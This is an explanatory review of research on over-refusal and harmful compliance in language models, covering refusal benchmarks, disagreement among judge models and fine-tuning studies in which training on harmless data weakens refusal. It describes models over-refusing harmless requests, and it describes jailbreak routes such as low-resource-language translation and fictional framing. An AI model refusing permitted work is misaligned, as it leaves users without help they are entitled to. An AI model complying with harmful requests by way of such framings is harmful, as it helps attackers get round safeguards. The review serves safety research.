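# Does training a model to answer borderline requests make it answer harmful ones?

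## What is a borderline request, and what would it mean for compliance to spread?

Large language models are programs that learn from large collections of text and write replies to people's requests. Companies that offer them as assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as a request for bomb-making instructions. This training also makes them refuse some requests they should answer, which researchers call over-refusal. Developers respond by training the models to answer more borderline requests, which are those near the line between what a model should answer and what it should refuse.

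Training a model to answer borderline requests might also make it answer harmful ones. This would be an example of transfer, a change in behaviour on a kind of request that was absent from the training data. The concern here is harmful compliance, which means giving real help with a request that every major developer's rules require the model to refuse. The model could comply when someone asks plainly, or only under a jailbreak, a rewording or framing that gets a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse.

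Developers loosen refusals between releases, so they need to know whether the loosening itself can weaken a model's resistance to jailbreaks. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) tested three successive releases of OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo on about 1,000 harmless prompts that other models tend to refuse. The refusal rate fell from 57% for the March 2023 release to 38% for the June release and 13% for the January 2024 release. The January release also refused only 62% of toxic prompts, and Cui and colleagues judged it less safe. OpenAI may have changed much else between releases, so these figures cannot show that looser refusals made the model less safe.

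### How a model learns to refuse

Without safeguards, a model that follows instructions follows malicious ones too, so developers have to teach refusal. One method is supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples; in the supervised kind, each example pairs a prompt with the reply that the developer wants. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, write the quantity that training minimises as

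L(θ) = −E [ Σₜ log π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the t-th token (a word or piece of a word) of the target reply, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ assigns to that token given the prompt and the earlier tokens. E is the average over a mixture of ordinary prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. The formula treats a refusal like any other text and doesn't mark which part of the prompt made refusal the right reply.

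In preference training, the other common method, people or a model judge which of two replies to a prompt is better. The developer fits a reward score to those judgments, then uses reinforcement learning to make high-scoring replies more frequent. On a harmful prompt, the refusal gets the higher score.

Training on a small number of refusals can make a model refuse many other prompts, including harmless ones. Lu and colleagues added 1,000 toxic prompts, each paired with a refusal, to 20,000 ordinary training examples. After training on this mix, two mid-sized open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, refused more than 90% of toxic prompts. Refusals of harmless prompts that merely sounded toxic rose to above 20% during the same training. In the early and middle stages of training, a smaller model had about a 10% probability of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

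Refusal training can spread to harmless requests because the examples don't show which part of a request makes it harmful. A request to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents contains harmful intent, but it also mentions offices, documents and cabinets, and the model learns to associate all of these with refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the harmful intent from training prompts and keeping the rest, so that the cabinet request became one about lawful access. The researchers then gave refusal training to a version of Llama 3 that lacked safeguards, weighting ordinary examples four times as heavily as harmful ones. The model's refusal rate rose from 4% to 71% on the cleaned-up prompts, and from 2% to 45% on loose paraphrases that dropped several of the original details.

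The refusals used in training carry little information, since most are short and alike. In experiments on Llama-3-8B, *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) found that training on a fixed refusal resembles training on any other fixed reply that ignores the prompt. A model can reach a low training loss this way without learning much about harm.

### Three kinds of borderline request

The most studied kind of borderline request is the pseudo-harmful request, which sounds dangerous but is harmless. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 of them, including questions about where to buy a can of coke and how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts made with small edits, such as a question about killing a person. The 70-billion-parameter chat version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts with its original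 system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and 14% without it. Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to lexical overfitting, meaning that the model reacts to a word like "kill" regardless of context that makes it harmless.

XSTest has since become easy for models, and Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, with results for 81 models, lists it as saturated. OR-Bench is larger and harder. Cui and colleagues had one model rewrite harmful prompts into harmless ones and kept those that a majority of three other models judged safe, which left 80,000 prompts in ten categories. One prompt asks for legitimate ways to protect one's assets from being discovered. They added a hard subset of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused (the set behind the GPT-3.5-turbo figures). They also added 600 toxic prompts so that a model could not do well by answering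 everything. They estimate that just under 2% of the prompts that pass the automatic filter are toxic. The share may be higher in the hard subset, because it contains only prompts that models had refused.

The answer to a dual-use request could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose, and the request doesn't make clear which one the user has in mind. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of someone who wants the electrical specifications for igniting a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The person could be a fireworks technician, a student with a physics exercise or someone building a weapon. OpenAI's o3 model answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem. It refused a version that sounded slightly more like a plan, although both versions asked for the same information.

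The dispute over policy-dependent requests is about the rules, since one developer allows what another forbids. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, found a question about getting high on marijuana edibles in an older set of supposedly forbidden prompts. Edibles are legal in many places, and GPT-4 readily answered. A developer can also allow some requests on a topic and forbid others. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) uses pairs of prompts about the same event or institution, one asking for facts, which the model should explain, and the other for advocacy, which it should refuse to write. Rules also change over time. Yuan and colleagues write that OpenAI replaced a rule against anything resembling advice for wrongdoing with a test of whether the reply would materially help someone do harm. Under the new rule, a model may give a broad overview of how car thieves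 work, which the old rule would have forbidden.

To select clearly harmful prompts, Souly and colleagues compared the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the hosting company DeepInfra. They kept six categories that all five prohibit, including violence, illegal goods and disinformation, and checked that current models refused every prompt they selected.

Most experiments on borderline training use pseudo-harmful prompts, where researchers can agree on the right answer, but the hardest decisions developers face concern dual-use and policy-dependent requests. In biology, for instance, *BioTIER* (2026) found that most of 52 models answered more than 98% of benign prompts, and that the exceptions came mainly from Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. The focus on pseudo-harmful prompts limits what the experiments can show. Someone who understood English perfectly could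 answer every pseudo-harmful prompt and refuse every harmful one, but could not tell apart two people who send the same dual-use question with different intentions. A method that distinguishes killing a Python process from killing a person may therefore not help with dual-use requests.

### How researchers measure refusal and harm

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define the over-refusal rate as the probability that a model refuses a harmless prompt, and the harmful compliance rate as the probability that it produces unsafe content in response to a harmful prompt. They had two judge models from different families label each reply. The over-refusal rate was stable across judges, but the harmful compliance rate differed substantially, so a harmful compliance rate means little unless we know which judge labeled the replies.

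A model may explain the safe part of a question and hold back the rest. *FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls this safe partial compliance and counts it separately from refusing and answering. It treats such a reply as useful when the prompt is harmless and as safe when the prompt is toxic.

Many fine-tuning studies report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that the model doesn't refuse. In the simplest version, a program searches each reply for phrases such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry" and counts every reply without one as a success. This method can mistake an answer for a refusal. Röttger and colleagues found that it scored GPT-4's advice on disposing of a dead hamster as a refusal because the reply opened with condolences.

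The opposite error is more serious for this question: phrase matching can count a reply as compliance because it lacks an apology, even if it gives no help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) translated harmful requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and sent them to three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The success rate was 96.0% by phrase matching but 2.7% by a judge model that checked for specific and convincing harmful help. They then read 50 replies from one of the models and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

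Souly and colleagues point to another cause: jailbreaks that get past a model's refusals tend to make the model less capable, so what comes out is often vague or incoherent. Their own score for a reply is

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two terms run from 0 to 1. They compared automated scores with human ratings of 1,361 replies. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, and their formula by 0.01. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also found that the best evaluators avoid a single overall verdict.

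A harmfulness score is a judge model's rating of how much real harmful help a reply gives, often from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit assistance). *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports this score alongside a phrase-based attack success rate (ASR) for models fine-tuned on harmless data. In one run, the ASR was 0.96 but the mean score was only 1.90. The ASR alone would suggest that the safeguards had collapsed. However, a low mean can still include many harmful replies. If every reply had scored either 1 or 5, a mean of 1.90 would require more than a fifth of them to score 5.

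### What the training could teach

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model to answer borderline prompts that it used to refuse, and the model now answers them. At least three different changes could explain this.

A model trained to answer borderline requests may become less ready to refuse in general. Harmful compliance should then rise, even on topics the training never touched, and it should rise most for harmful requests the model had only narrowly refused. Alternatively, the model may get better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, in which case over-refusal should drop while harmful compliance stays level or falls. Or it may learn a local habit tied to some surface feature of the training prompts, such as a stock phrase or a keyword in a fixed position. It should then treat harmful requests without that feature as it did before. Wang and colleagues frame their study around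 the contrast between such a local habit and a general weakening of refusal, and expect harm to spread only if refusal weakens in general.

A small calculation shows how far apart these predictions are. Suppose a model scores each request for perceived harm and refuses those above a threshold of 1.5. The scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 1 for borderline requests and 3 for harmful ones. The model then refuses 31% of borderline requests and answers 7% of harmful ones.

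| What changes | Threshold | Mean, borderline | Mean, harmful | Borderline refused | Harmful answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (before training) | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 31% | 7% |
| Readiness to refuse | 2.5 | 1 | 3 | 7% | 31% |
| Readiness to refuse and ability to distinguish | 2.5 | 1 | 4 | 7% | 7% |
| Habit, on prompts with the surface feature | 1.5 | 0 | 2 | 7% | 31% |
| Habit, on all other prompts | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 31% | 7% |

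Moving the threshold to 2.5 cuts borderline refusals to 7% but raises harmful compliance to 31%, which swaps the two failure rates. If training also moves the harmful mean to 4, borderline refusals still fall to 7% and harmful compliance stays at 7%. The last two rows assume the model has learned to subtract 1 from the perceived harm of any prompt with a particular surface feature. It complies with other harmful prompts no more often than before, but it complies with 31% of those to which an attacker adds the feature. Röttger and colleagues raise a similar worry when they suggest that it may be worth refusing some harmless requests set in fiction, because a model that accepts "in a video game" as an excuse may accept it for any request.

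Signal detection theory, a method from psychology for analysing yes-or-no judgments, separates the threshold from the ability to distinguish. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, apply it to refusal. Let H be the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses, F the share of harmless prompts that it refuses, and z the function that turns a share into a number of standard deviations. Then

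d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where d′ measures how well refusals separate harmful from harmless, and a lower c means a greater readiness to refuse. In the example, the higher threshold leaves d′ at 2 and moves c from −0.5 to 0.5. The shift in the harmful mean raises d′ to 3.

Gupta and Tanwisuth varied the system prompts of 13 models and found that the wording changed c much more than d′. All 13 were more ready to refuse when the instructions stressed refusing than when they stressed answering. The models differed widely in their ability to distinguish (d′), though the three proprietary ones answered only 28 to 30 test requests each. Unlike a system prompt, fine-tuning changes a model's parameters, so the result does not show which of c and d′ borderline training would change.

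The rate of harmful compliance alone also can't show whether the model learned to judge harm better or only learned a habit tied to surface features of the training prompts. The rate could stay at 7% after training in either case, and both would look like success on prompts that resemble the training data. New borderline prompts without those features can distinguish the two, because a model with a better sense of harm will answer more of them, while a model with only a habit will still refuse 31%.

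## Do models that refuse fewer harmless requests comply with more harmful ones?

If models differed only in how readily they refuse, those that refused fewer harmless requests would always answer more harmful ones. Two studies have tested whether this holds across many models. Cui and colleagues found a strong trade-off in 2024, while Al Hasan and Biswas found almost none in 2026.

### A strong correlation in 2024

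Cui and colleagues gave OR-Bench's hard harmless prompts and its toxic prompts to 32 models from eight families, including proprietary models such as Claude and GPT-4. Models that refused more toxic prompts generally refused more harmless ones too. The rank correlation between the two refusal rates was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

There were large exceptions. GPT-4 Turbo and the last GPT-3.5-turbo release each refused 12.7% of the hard harmless prompts, but GPT-4 Turbo answered 3.5% of the toxic prompts and GPT-3.5-turbo answered 37.9%. The table below gives the two signal-detection measures from the previous section for six of the models. A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

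| Model | Toxic refused | Hard harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.4% | 88.0% | 1.3 | −1.8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 98.1% | 91.0% | 0.7 | −1.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 12.7% | 3.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.7% | 37.7% | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 72.8% | 9.7% | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (January 2024) | 62.1% | 12.7% | 1.4 | 0.4 |

The models differ widely on both measures. The d′ values are only a rough guide because Cui and colleagues built the hard set from prompts that several large models had refused. This makes cautious models look worse at telling harmless prompts from harmful ones. The correlation covers 32 models, all from 2023 and 2024, which developers have since replaced.

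### Almost no correlation in 2026

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 open-weight models on four sets of prompts. Besides OR-Bench and XSTest, they used ToxiGen, which contains hateful and harmless statements about demographic groups, and BOLD, which contains mostly harmless openings from Wikipedia. The models gave more than 7.1 million replies, and a judge model labelled each one as a refusal, a safe answer or an unsafe answer.

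Al Hasan and Biswas's main result was a correlation of −0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance (p = 0.89). A trade-off would make this correlation clearly negative, because they counted answers to harmful prompts, whereas Cui and colleagues counted refusals. They conclude that a model's tendency to refuse harmless prompts gives essentially no information about its vulnerability to harmful ones.

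Individual models on OR-Bench illustrate the point:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Toxic prompts given an unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen-2.5-7B and DeepSeek-R1-7B both answer nearly every harmless prompt, but DeepSeek-R1-7B gives unsafe answers to almost a third of the toxic prompts, while Qwen-2.5-7B does so for about one prompt in the whole toxic set. Airavata, a model from India, does badly on both harmless and toxic prompts. A model can therefore refuse very few harmless requests and still be safe on plain harmful ones, at least for the kinds of harm in OR-Bench. This rules out a strict trade-off, but models that refuse fewer harmless requests could still comply with more harmful ones on average.

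### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the gap comes from one model. Al Hasan and Biswas report a linear correlation,

r = Σ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ (xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ (yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

where xᵢ is the over-refusal rate of model i, yᵢ is its harmful compliance rate, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. A model far from both averages has a large effect on the sum in the numerator. Airavata's over-refusal rate is 40.70% and no other model's is above 11.12%. Its harmful compliance is also above average, so it adds about 186 to the numerator, while the other 20 models together contribute about −232. Without Airavata, the correlation on OR-Bench is about −0.40.

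Cui and colleagues used a rank correlation, which limits the effect of such outliers by replacing each rate with its position in the ranking. The same method gives about −0.31 for all 21 models. (Like the published figure, both recalculations leave out Llama-3.3-70B, which appears in the full results but also served as the judge.) So the 2026 data give some evidence of a trade-off, but a much weaker one than Cui and colleagues found. Their correlation is −0.89 when one counts answers to toxic prompts instead of refusals.

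The data also cover only 21 models, so they are compatible with both no relationship and a moderate trade-off. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around −0.032 runs from about −0.46 to 0.41.

The choice of models probably explains some of the remaining difference. Cui and colleagues included models that refused anywhere from 3% to more than 99% of the hard harmless prompts, and a wider range tends to produce a stronger correlation. Their 32 models also include several from the same developers, such as five Claude models and three Gemini models. Al Hasan and Biswas found that models within a family behave more alike than models from different families, so the 32 models provide fewer than 32 independent comparisons.

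The two studies also used different harmless prompts. The narrow confidence intervals in the 2026 results imply that Al Hasan and Biswas used OR-Bench's full set of 80,000, which is much easier than the hard subset. Llama-2-7B refused 10.38% of harmless prompts in their test and 87.4% of the hard subset in the earlier study. Some prompts in the hard subset may really be harmful. A model that is good at refusing harmful requests would refuse those too, which would raise the correlation without any over-refusal.

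Finally, the studies measured different things on toxic prompts. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of both harmless and toxic prompts, so a general tendency to refuse raises both numbers. Al Hasan and Biswas counted unsafe content. A model that responds to a toxic prompt by correcting its premise has neither refused nor produced unsafe content, so counting unsafe content is closer to measuring what matters for safety.

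### Judges disagree about harm

A drawback of counting unsafe content is that the result depends on what the judge model classifies as unsafe. Al Hasan and Biswas used two judges, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-32B, whose over-refusal rates correlated at 0.990 but whose harmful compliance rates correlated at only 0.356. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance rate was 0.11% with one judge and 1.12% with the other. The judges' labels differed mostly on replies that gave partial or indirect help, or that opened with a warning and then answered.

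One author read 50 XSTest replies on which the judges had disagreed, and agreed with the Llama judge on 47 and the Qwen judge on 41. Two judges that give different verdicts can't both match a human, so these figures make sense only if the check treated a refusal and a safe answer as the same verdict. The results give some reason to prefer the Llama judge, but the check was small and had only one reader.

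This much disagreement can hide a real trade-off. If both judges are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the expected correlation is

observed r = true r × √(0.990 × 0.356) ≈ 0.59 × true r

and even a perfect trade-off would appear as only about −0.59. The 0.356 pools all four sets of prompts, so the right correction for OR-Bench alone could be quite different. It is still a reason not to read a correlation near zero as proof that the two errors are unrelated.

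### How many prompts a comparison needs

Small differences in harmful compliance are hard to detect even with a perfect judge. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of harmful prompts and another to 2%. That doubling could matter a great deal for a model with millions of users. The number of prompts needed per model is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 prompts.

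Common test sets are smaller. AIMS lists 400 prompts in HarmBench, 995 in Anthropic Red Team, 938 in Do-Not-Answer and 100 in SimpleSafetyTests. One of the Do-Not-Answer prompts asks for a dirty joke, which isn't clearly harmful. A test with 400 prompts can reliably distinguish a rate of 1% only from rates of about 4% or more, and a test with 100 prompts only from rates of about 10% or more.

The formula assumes that the two models fail independently. If both models answer the same prompts and the less safe model fails on every prompt that the safer one fails on, a paired comparison needs only about 800 prompts. Real comparisons will usually need a number between 800 and the formula's result.

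Repeating the same prompts helps less than adding new ones, because failures cluster on particular requests. Arena, a company that ranks AI models, tested 15 open-weight models as agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) on 735 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026) that MiniMax's M3.1 Flash complied in 44.2% of attempts and complied at least once on 68.3% of the requests. If every attempt had independently had the same chance of success, the model would have complied at least once on about 95% of the requests.

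Measured compliance rates contain both sampling error and judge error. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*, a published safety test, lists the choice of prompts, mistakes by the evaluator models and variation in a model's replies to the same prompt among its limitations. Using more prompts reduces the sampling error from the choice of prompts but doesn't correct a judge that is consistently too strict or too lenient. ToxiGen is large enough that the sampling error on Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance was about 0.02 percentage points, yet the two judges' estimates differed by a factor of ten.

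### Comparisons of current models

The models in both studies are old by the standards of late 2026, but harmful compliance still varies widely in newer tests. In the Arena test, models complied on about 15% of attempts on average, ranging from 3.6% for Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for M3.1 Flash. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) reports results from the data company Scale AI on 1,849 prompts about cyberattacks. The top open-weight model gave replies that broke the test's rules on 44% of the prompts. Among closed frontier models, the highest rate was below 16%, and two models had rates below 1%. Harmful compliance rates alone can't show a trade-off, since a model with a low rate may be good at recognising harm or may simply refuse a lot.

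The Safety Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, measures both refusal of harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones. The company's *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced the index on December 1 with 56 models. The index combines five tests, including a version of OR-Bench and a new test of whether refusals hold under common jailbreak techniques. It pairs harmful requests with harmless ones about the same type of harm, so a model can't do well by refusing everything on a sensitive topic.

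The index score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests answered, with refusals counting for more. Artificial Analysis justifies the weighting by the severity of the harms, including only those that are almost universally condemned and have no legitimate use. A single score can hide the trade-off between the two shares. Suppose refusals counted twice as much as answers. A model that refused 99% of harmful requests and answered 70% of harmless ones would score 89.3, and so would one that refused 90% and answered 88%. Checking whether models that answer more harmless requests also comply with more harmful ones therefore requires looking at each share separately.

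The index also leaves out areas where the right response is a matter of judgment or depends heavily on context, such as ideological preference and data privacy. Many policy-dependent requests fall in those areas, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles them.

### Why comparing models cannot settle the causal question

Even a precise correlation across models would not show what happens when a developer trains one model to refuse less. Models differ in size, training data and the effort their developers put into safety, and each of these can affect both how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it complies with harmful ones. A developer with a large safety team might produce a model that rarely makes either error. If such models were compared with those of less careful developers, there would be no visible trade-off, or the two errors would even rise and fall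 together, although training any single model to refuse less might still make it less safe.

Filters outside the model can also hide changes in how the model itself responds to harmful requests. Artificial Analysis tests proprietary models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen for harmful content. This matches what a determined attacker could do with each. But a proprietary service's refusal may come from a filter, so the model could have become more compliant without any change in the score.

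Comparing successive releases from one developer holds more constant, but the results are also mixed. From Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal in the 2026 audit fell from 11.12% to 3.67%, while harmful compliance rose from 0.30% to 0.46%, a difference of about one reply. From version 1.5 to version 2.5 of Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, over-refusal barely changed (0.85% to 0.80%), but harmful compliance fell from 4.30% to 0.16%. Cui and colleagues similarly found that OpenAI's GPT-4 models refused far more toxic prompts than the last GPT-3.5-turbo, with about the same over-refusal. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was much safer than Gemini 1.0 Pro, but it refused 88.0% of the hard harmless prompts, up from 9.7%.

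The Gemini and GPT-3.5-turbo releases fit a trade-off between over-refusal and harmful compliance, but in the Qwen releases harmful compliance fell without a rise in over-refusal. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of training a model to answer more borderline requests, because a developer may also strengthen the model's defences in the same release. Harmful compliance could then stay level even if the first change alone would have raised it.

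Developers' own reports are hard to use for this purpose because they often don't share the same tests. Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *HELM Safety*, observed that developers who published safety results generally chose a narrow and idiosyncratic set of tests. They cite other researchers' count that only 12 of 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018 had been used to evaluate leading models by March 2024. If a developer changes its tests between releases, a reader can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the model or the tests.

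A better comparison keeps the model fixed and changes one thing. Cui and colleagues did this by instructing each model, in the system prompt, to be helpful and safe. GPT-3.5-turbo then refused about 35 percentage points more of the toxic prompts, but also about 55 points more of the harmless ones. Mistral Large refused about 20 points more of the toxic prompts and about 10 points more of the harmless ones. These tests used instructions to make the models stricter, so training a model to refuse less could affect harmful requests differently.

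## Does training on ordinary harmless data weaken refusal?

Fine-tuning experiments start from one model and change only its training, so they avoid most of the problems of comparing different models. Many train the model on ordinary instructions that it had no reason to refuse, such as requests to list ideas or convert units. In most of these experiments, the model became less likely to refuse harmful requests, sometimes much less likely.

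### The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 on two public datasets. Alpaca pairs about 52,000 instructions with answers from an OpenAI model, and Dolly pairs about 15,000 instructions with answers written by people. The researchers removed safety-related examples and trained each model on the remaining data for one pass.

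They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, 30 from each of 11 categories that OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies prohibited. Later studies call this test set HEx-PHI. GPT-4 gave each reply a harmfulness score from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of replies that scored 5.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
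| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Explicitly harmful data weakened refusal far more. Five passes through 100 harmful examples raised the same share to 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. But the Llama 2 results in the table came from Meta's officially recommended settings, so careless training doesn't explain them.

Harmful compliance generally rose further when Qi and colleagues increased the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, or reduced the batch size, the number of examples behind each update. More passes through the data did not consistently increase compliance, perhaps because an overfitted model also gets worse at writing harmful answers. *DataRx* (2026) also found that the learning rate matters, and that a Mistral model with weak initial safeguards lost much of its safety even at a low rate. The paper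 suggests that earlier studies may have underestimated the risk because they used well-safeguarded models and cautious settings.

Refusal also weakened more for malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and on every dataset. Qi and colleagues suggest that the original safety training may have covered these categories less well. Whether a model should help with political campaigning depends more on the developer's policy than on clear harm, so part of the weakening may involve requests that some developers would allow.

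### Results on newer models

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated the Alpaca and Dolly experiments on a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. They ran each experiment five times, changing only the random seed, and tested the fine-tuned models on the 440 unsafe instructions in SORRY-Bench. Both models complied with substantially more of these instructions after training on either dataset.

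Compliance varied between training runs. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the instructions under one seed and 82% under another, so a study that trained each model once could report a nine-point difference between two identical treatments. SORRY-Bench also includes requests for unqualified medical or legal advice, which aren't all clearly harmful. When Fraser and colleagues looked at hate speech, the Llama model complied more often after training on Dolly, but the average toxicity of its replies changed relatively little. The Mistral model's replies did become more toxic.

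Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, used a stricter measure, the StrongREJECT evaluator, which scores replies from 0 to 1 and gives little credit for a vague answer. They trained each model on Dolly for one pass and tested it on prompts from five HEx-PHI categories.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.026 | 0.300 |
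| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 0.088 | 0.204 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 0.095 | 0.224 |

So the fine-tuned models refused less often and also gave more real help. The larger Qwen model did no better than the smaller one. The researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) report the largest effects in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They fine-tuned two models on 100 random Alpaca examples for five epochs. When they updated all the parameters, the attack success rate (ASR) on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training beforehand gave little protection. When they first trained the Llama model on 10,000 more refusals, its ASR still rose from 0% to 59.6%.

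Some of this reflects general damage to the Llama model. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after the 100 examples and to 28.0% after 5,000, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-7B gives clearer evidence of weakened refusal, because its ASR rose by 56 points while its MMLU score fell by less than 5.

LoRA made a large difference. After training on 100 examples with LoRA, the ASR was 2.4% for the Llama model and 4.5% for the Qwen model, both slightly lower than before training. With 5,000 examples, it was 44.8% for Llama and 9.1% for Qwen. Harmless data can therefore leave refusal almost unchanged or nearly eliminate it, depending on the model, the amount of data and the training method.

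### Which harmless examples do the most damage

He, Xia and Henderson (2024), in *What is in Your Safe Data?*, found that the format of harmless training examples strongly affected how much they weakened refusal. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on different sets of 100 Alpaca examples, then measured the share of its replies to harmful prompts that a judge model gave the top harmfulness score. That share was 13.0% after training on random examples, 39.4% after requests for lists and 56.3% after maths questions. They also found a set of 100 harmless examples that raised the share to 71.0%, compared with 65.8% for 100 explicitly harmful examples.

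In *RefusalGuard* (2026), LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also substantially weakened refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, though less than training on harmful data did.

Comparisons within each of these studies are more reliable than comparisons between them. With 100 random Alpaca examples, He and colleagues measured 25.9% for Llama-3-8B, while Guo and colleagues measured 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B with the same number of examples. The two teams used different test prompts and judges, and He and colleagues counted only replies with the highest possible score.

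Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tried to put a risk score on every example in a dataset. They first trained a copy of the model on harmful data and called the resulting change in its parameters a danger direction, V. They then trained the original model on harmless data and measured its drift in that direction after each step t:

drift(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / ‖V‖

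Here θ₀ is the list of parameters before training, θₜ is the list after t steps, and ‖V‖ is the length of V. The drift grew throughout training on both Alpaca and Dolly for all three models tested.

Safety and drift sometimes changed at different rates. When Qwen3-8B was trained on 5,000 Dolly examples, the drift first rose from 0 to about 6, while a safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then grew more slowly, but the score dropped below 1. A developer who tested this model partway through training might have concluded that its safeguards were still working.

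The researchers scored each example by how strongly it would push the model in the danger direction and away from a safer one. To check the scores, they ranked the examples by score and trained separate models on groups of 1,000 from different parts of the ranking. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after training on each group from the Dolly dataset.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
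|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71% | 29% | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 80% | 57% | 37% | 5% | 5% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3% | 0% |

The attack success rate fell steadily from the highest-risk group to the lowest in 10 of 12 cases. Earlier scoring methods, including two from He and colleagues, produced this pattern in at most one of six cases. Scores from Qwen3-8B also ranked the groups correctly for Llama-3.1-8B and the much larger Qwen3-32B, so the risk depends partly on the examples themselves.

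### Does refusal depend on the first few words?

Models tend to open their refusals in the same way. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its replies to HEx-PHI with "I cannot" or "I apologize". Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes these opening tokens, which they call shallow safety alignment. To test this, they took harmful replies and measured how much a safety-trained model's predictions differed from those of the same model before safety training:

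Dₖ = Σᵥ p(v) log [ p(v) / q(v) ]

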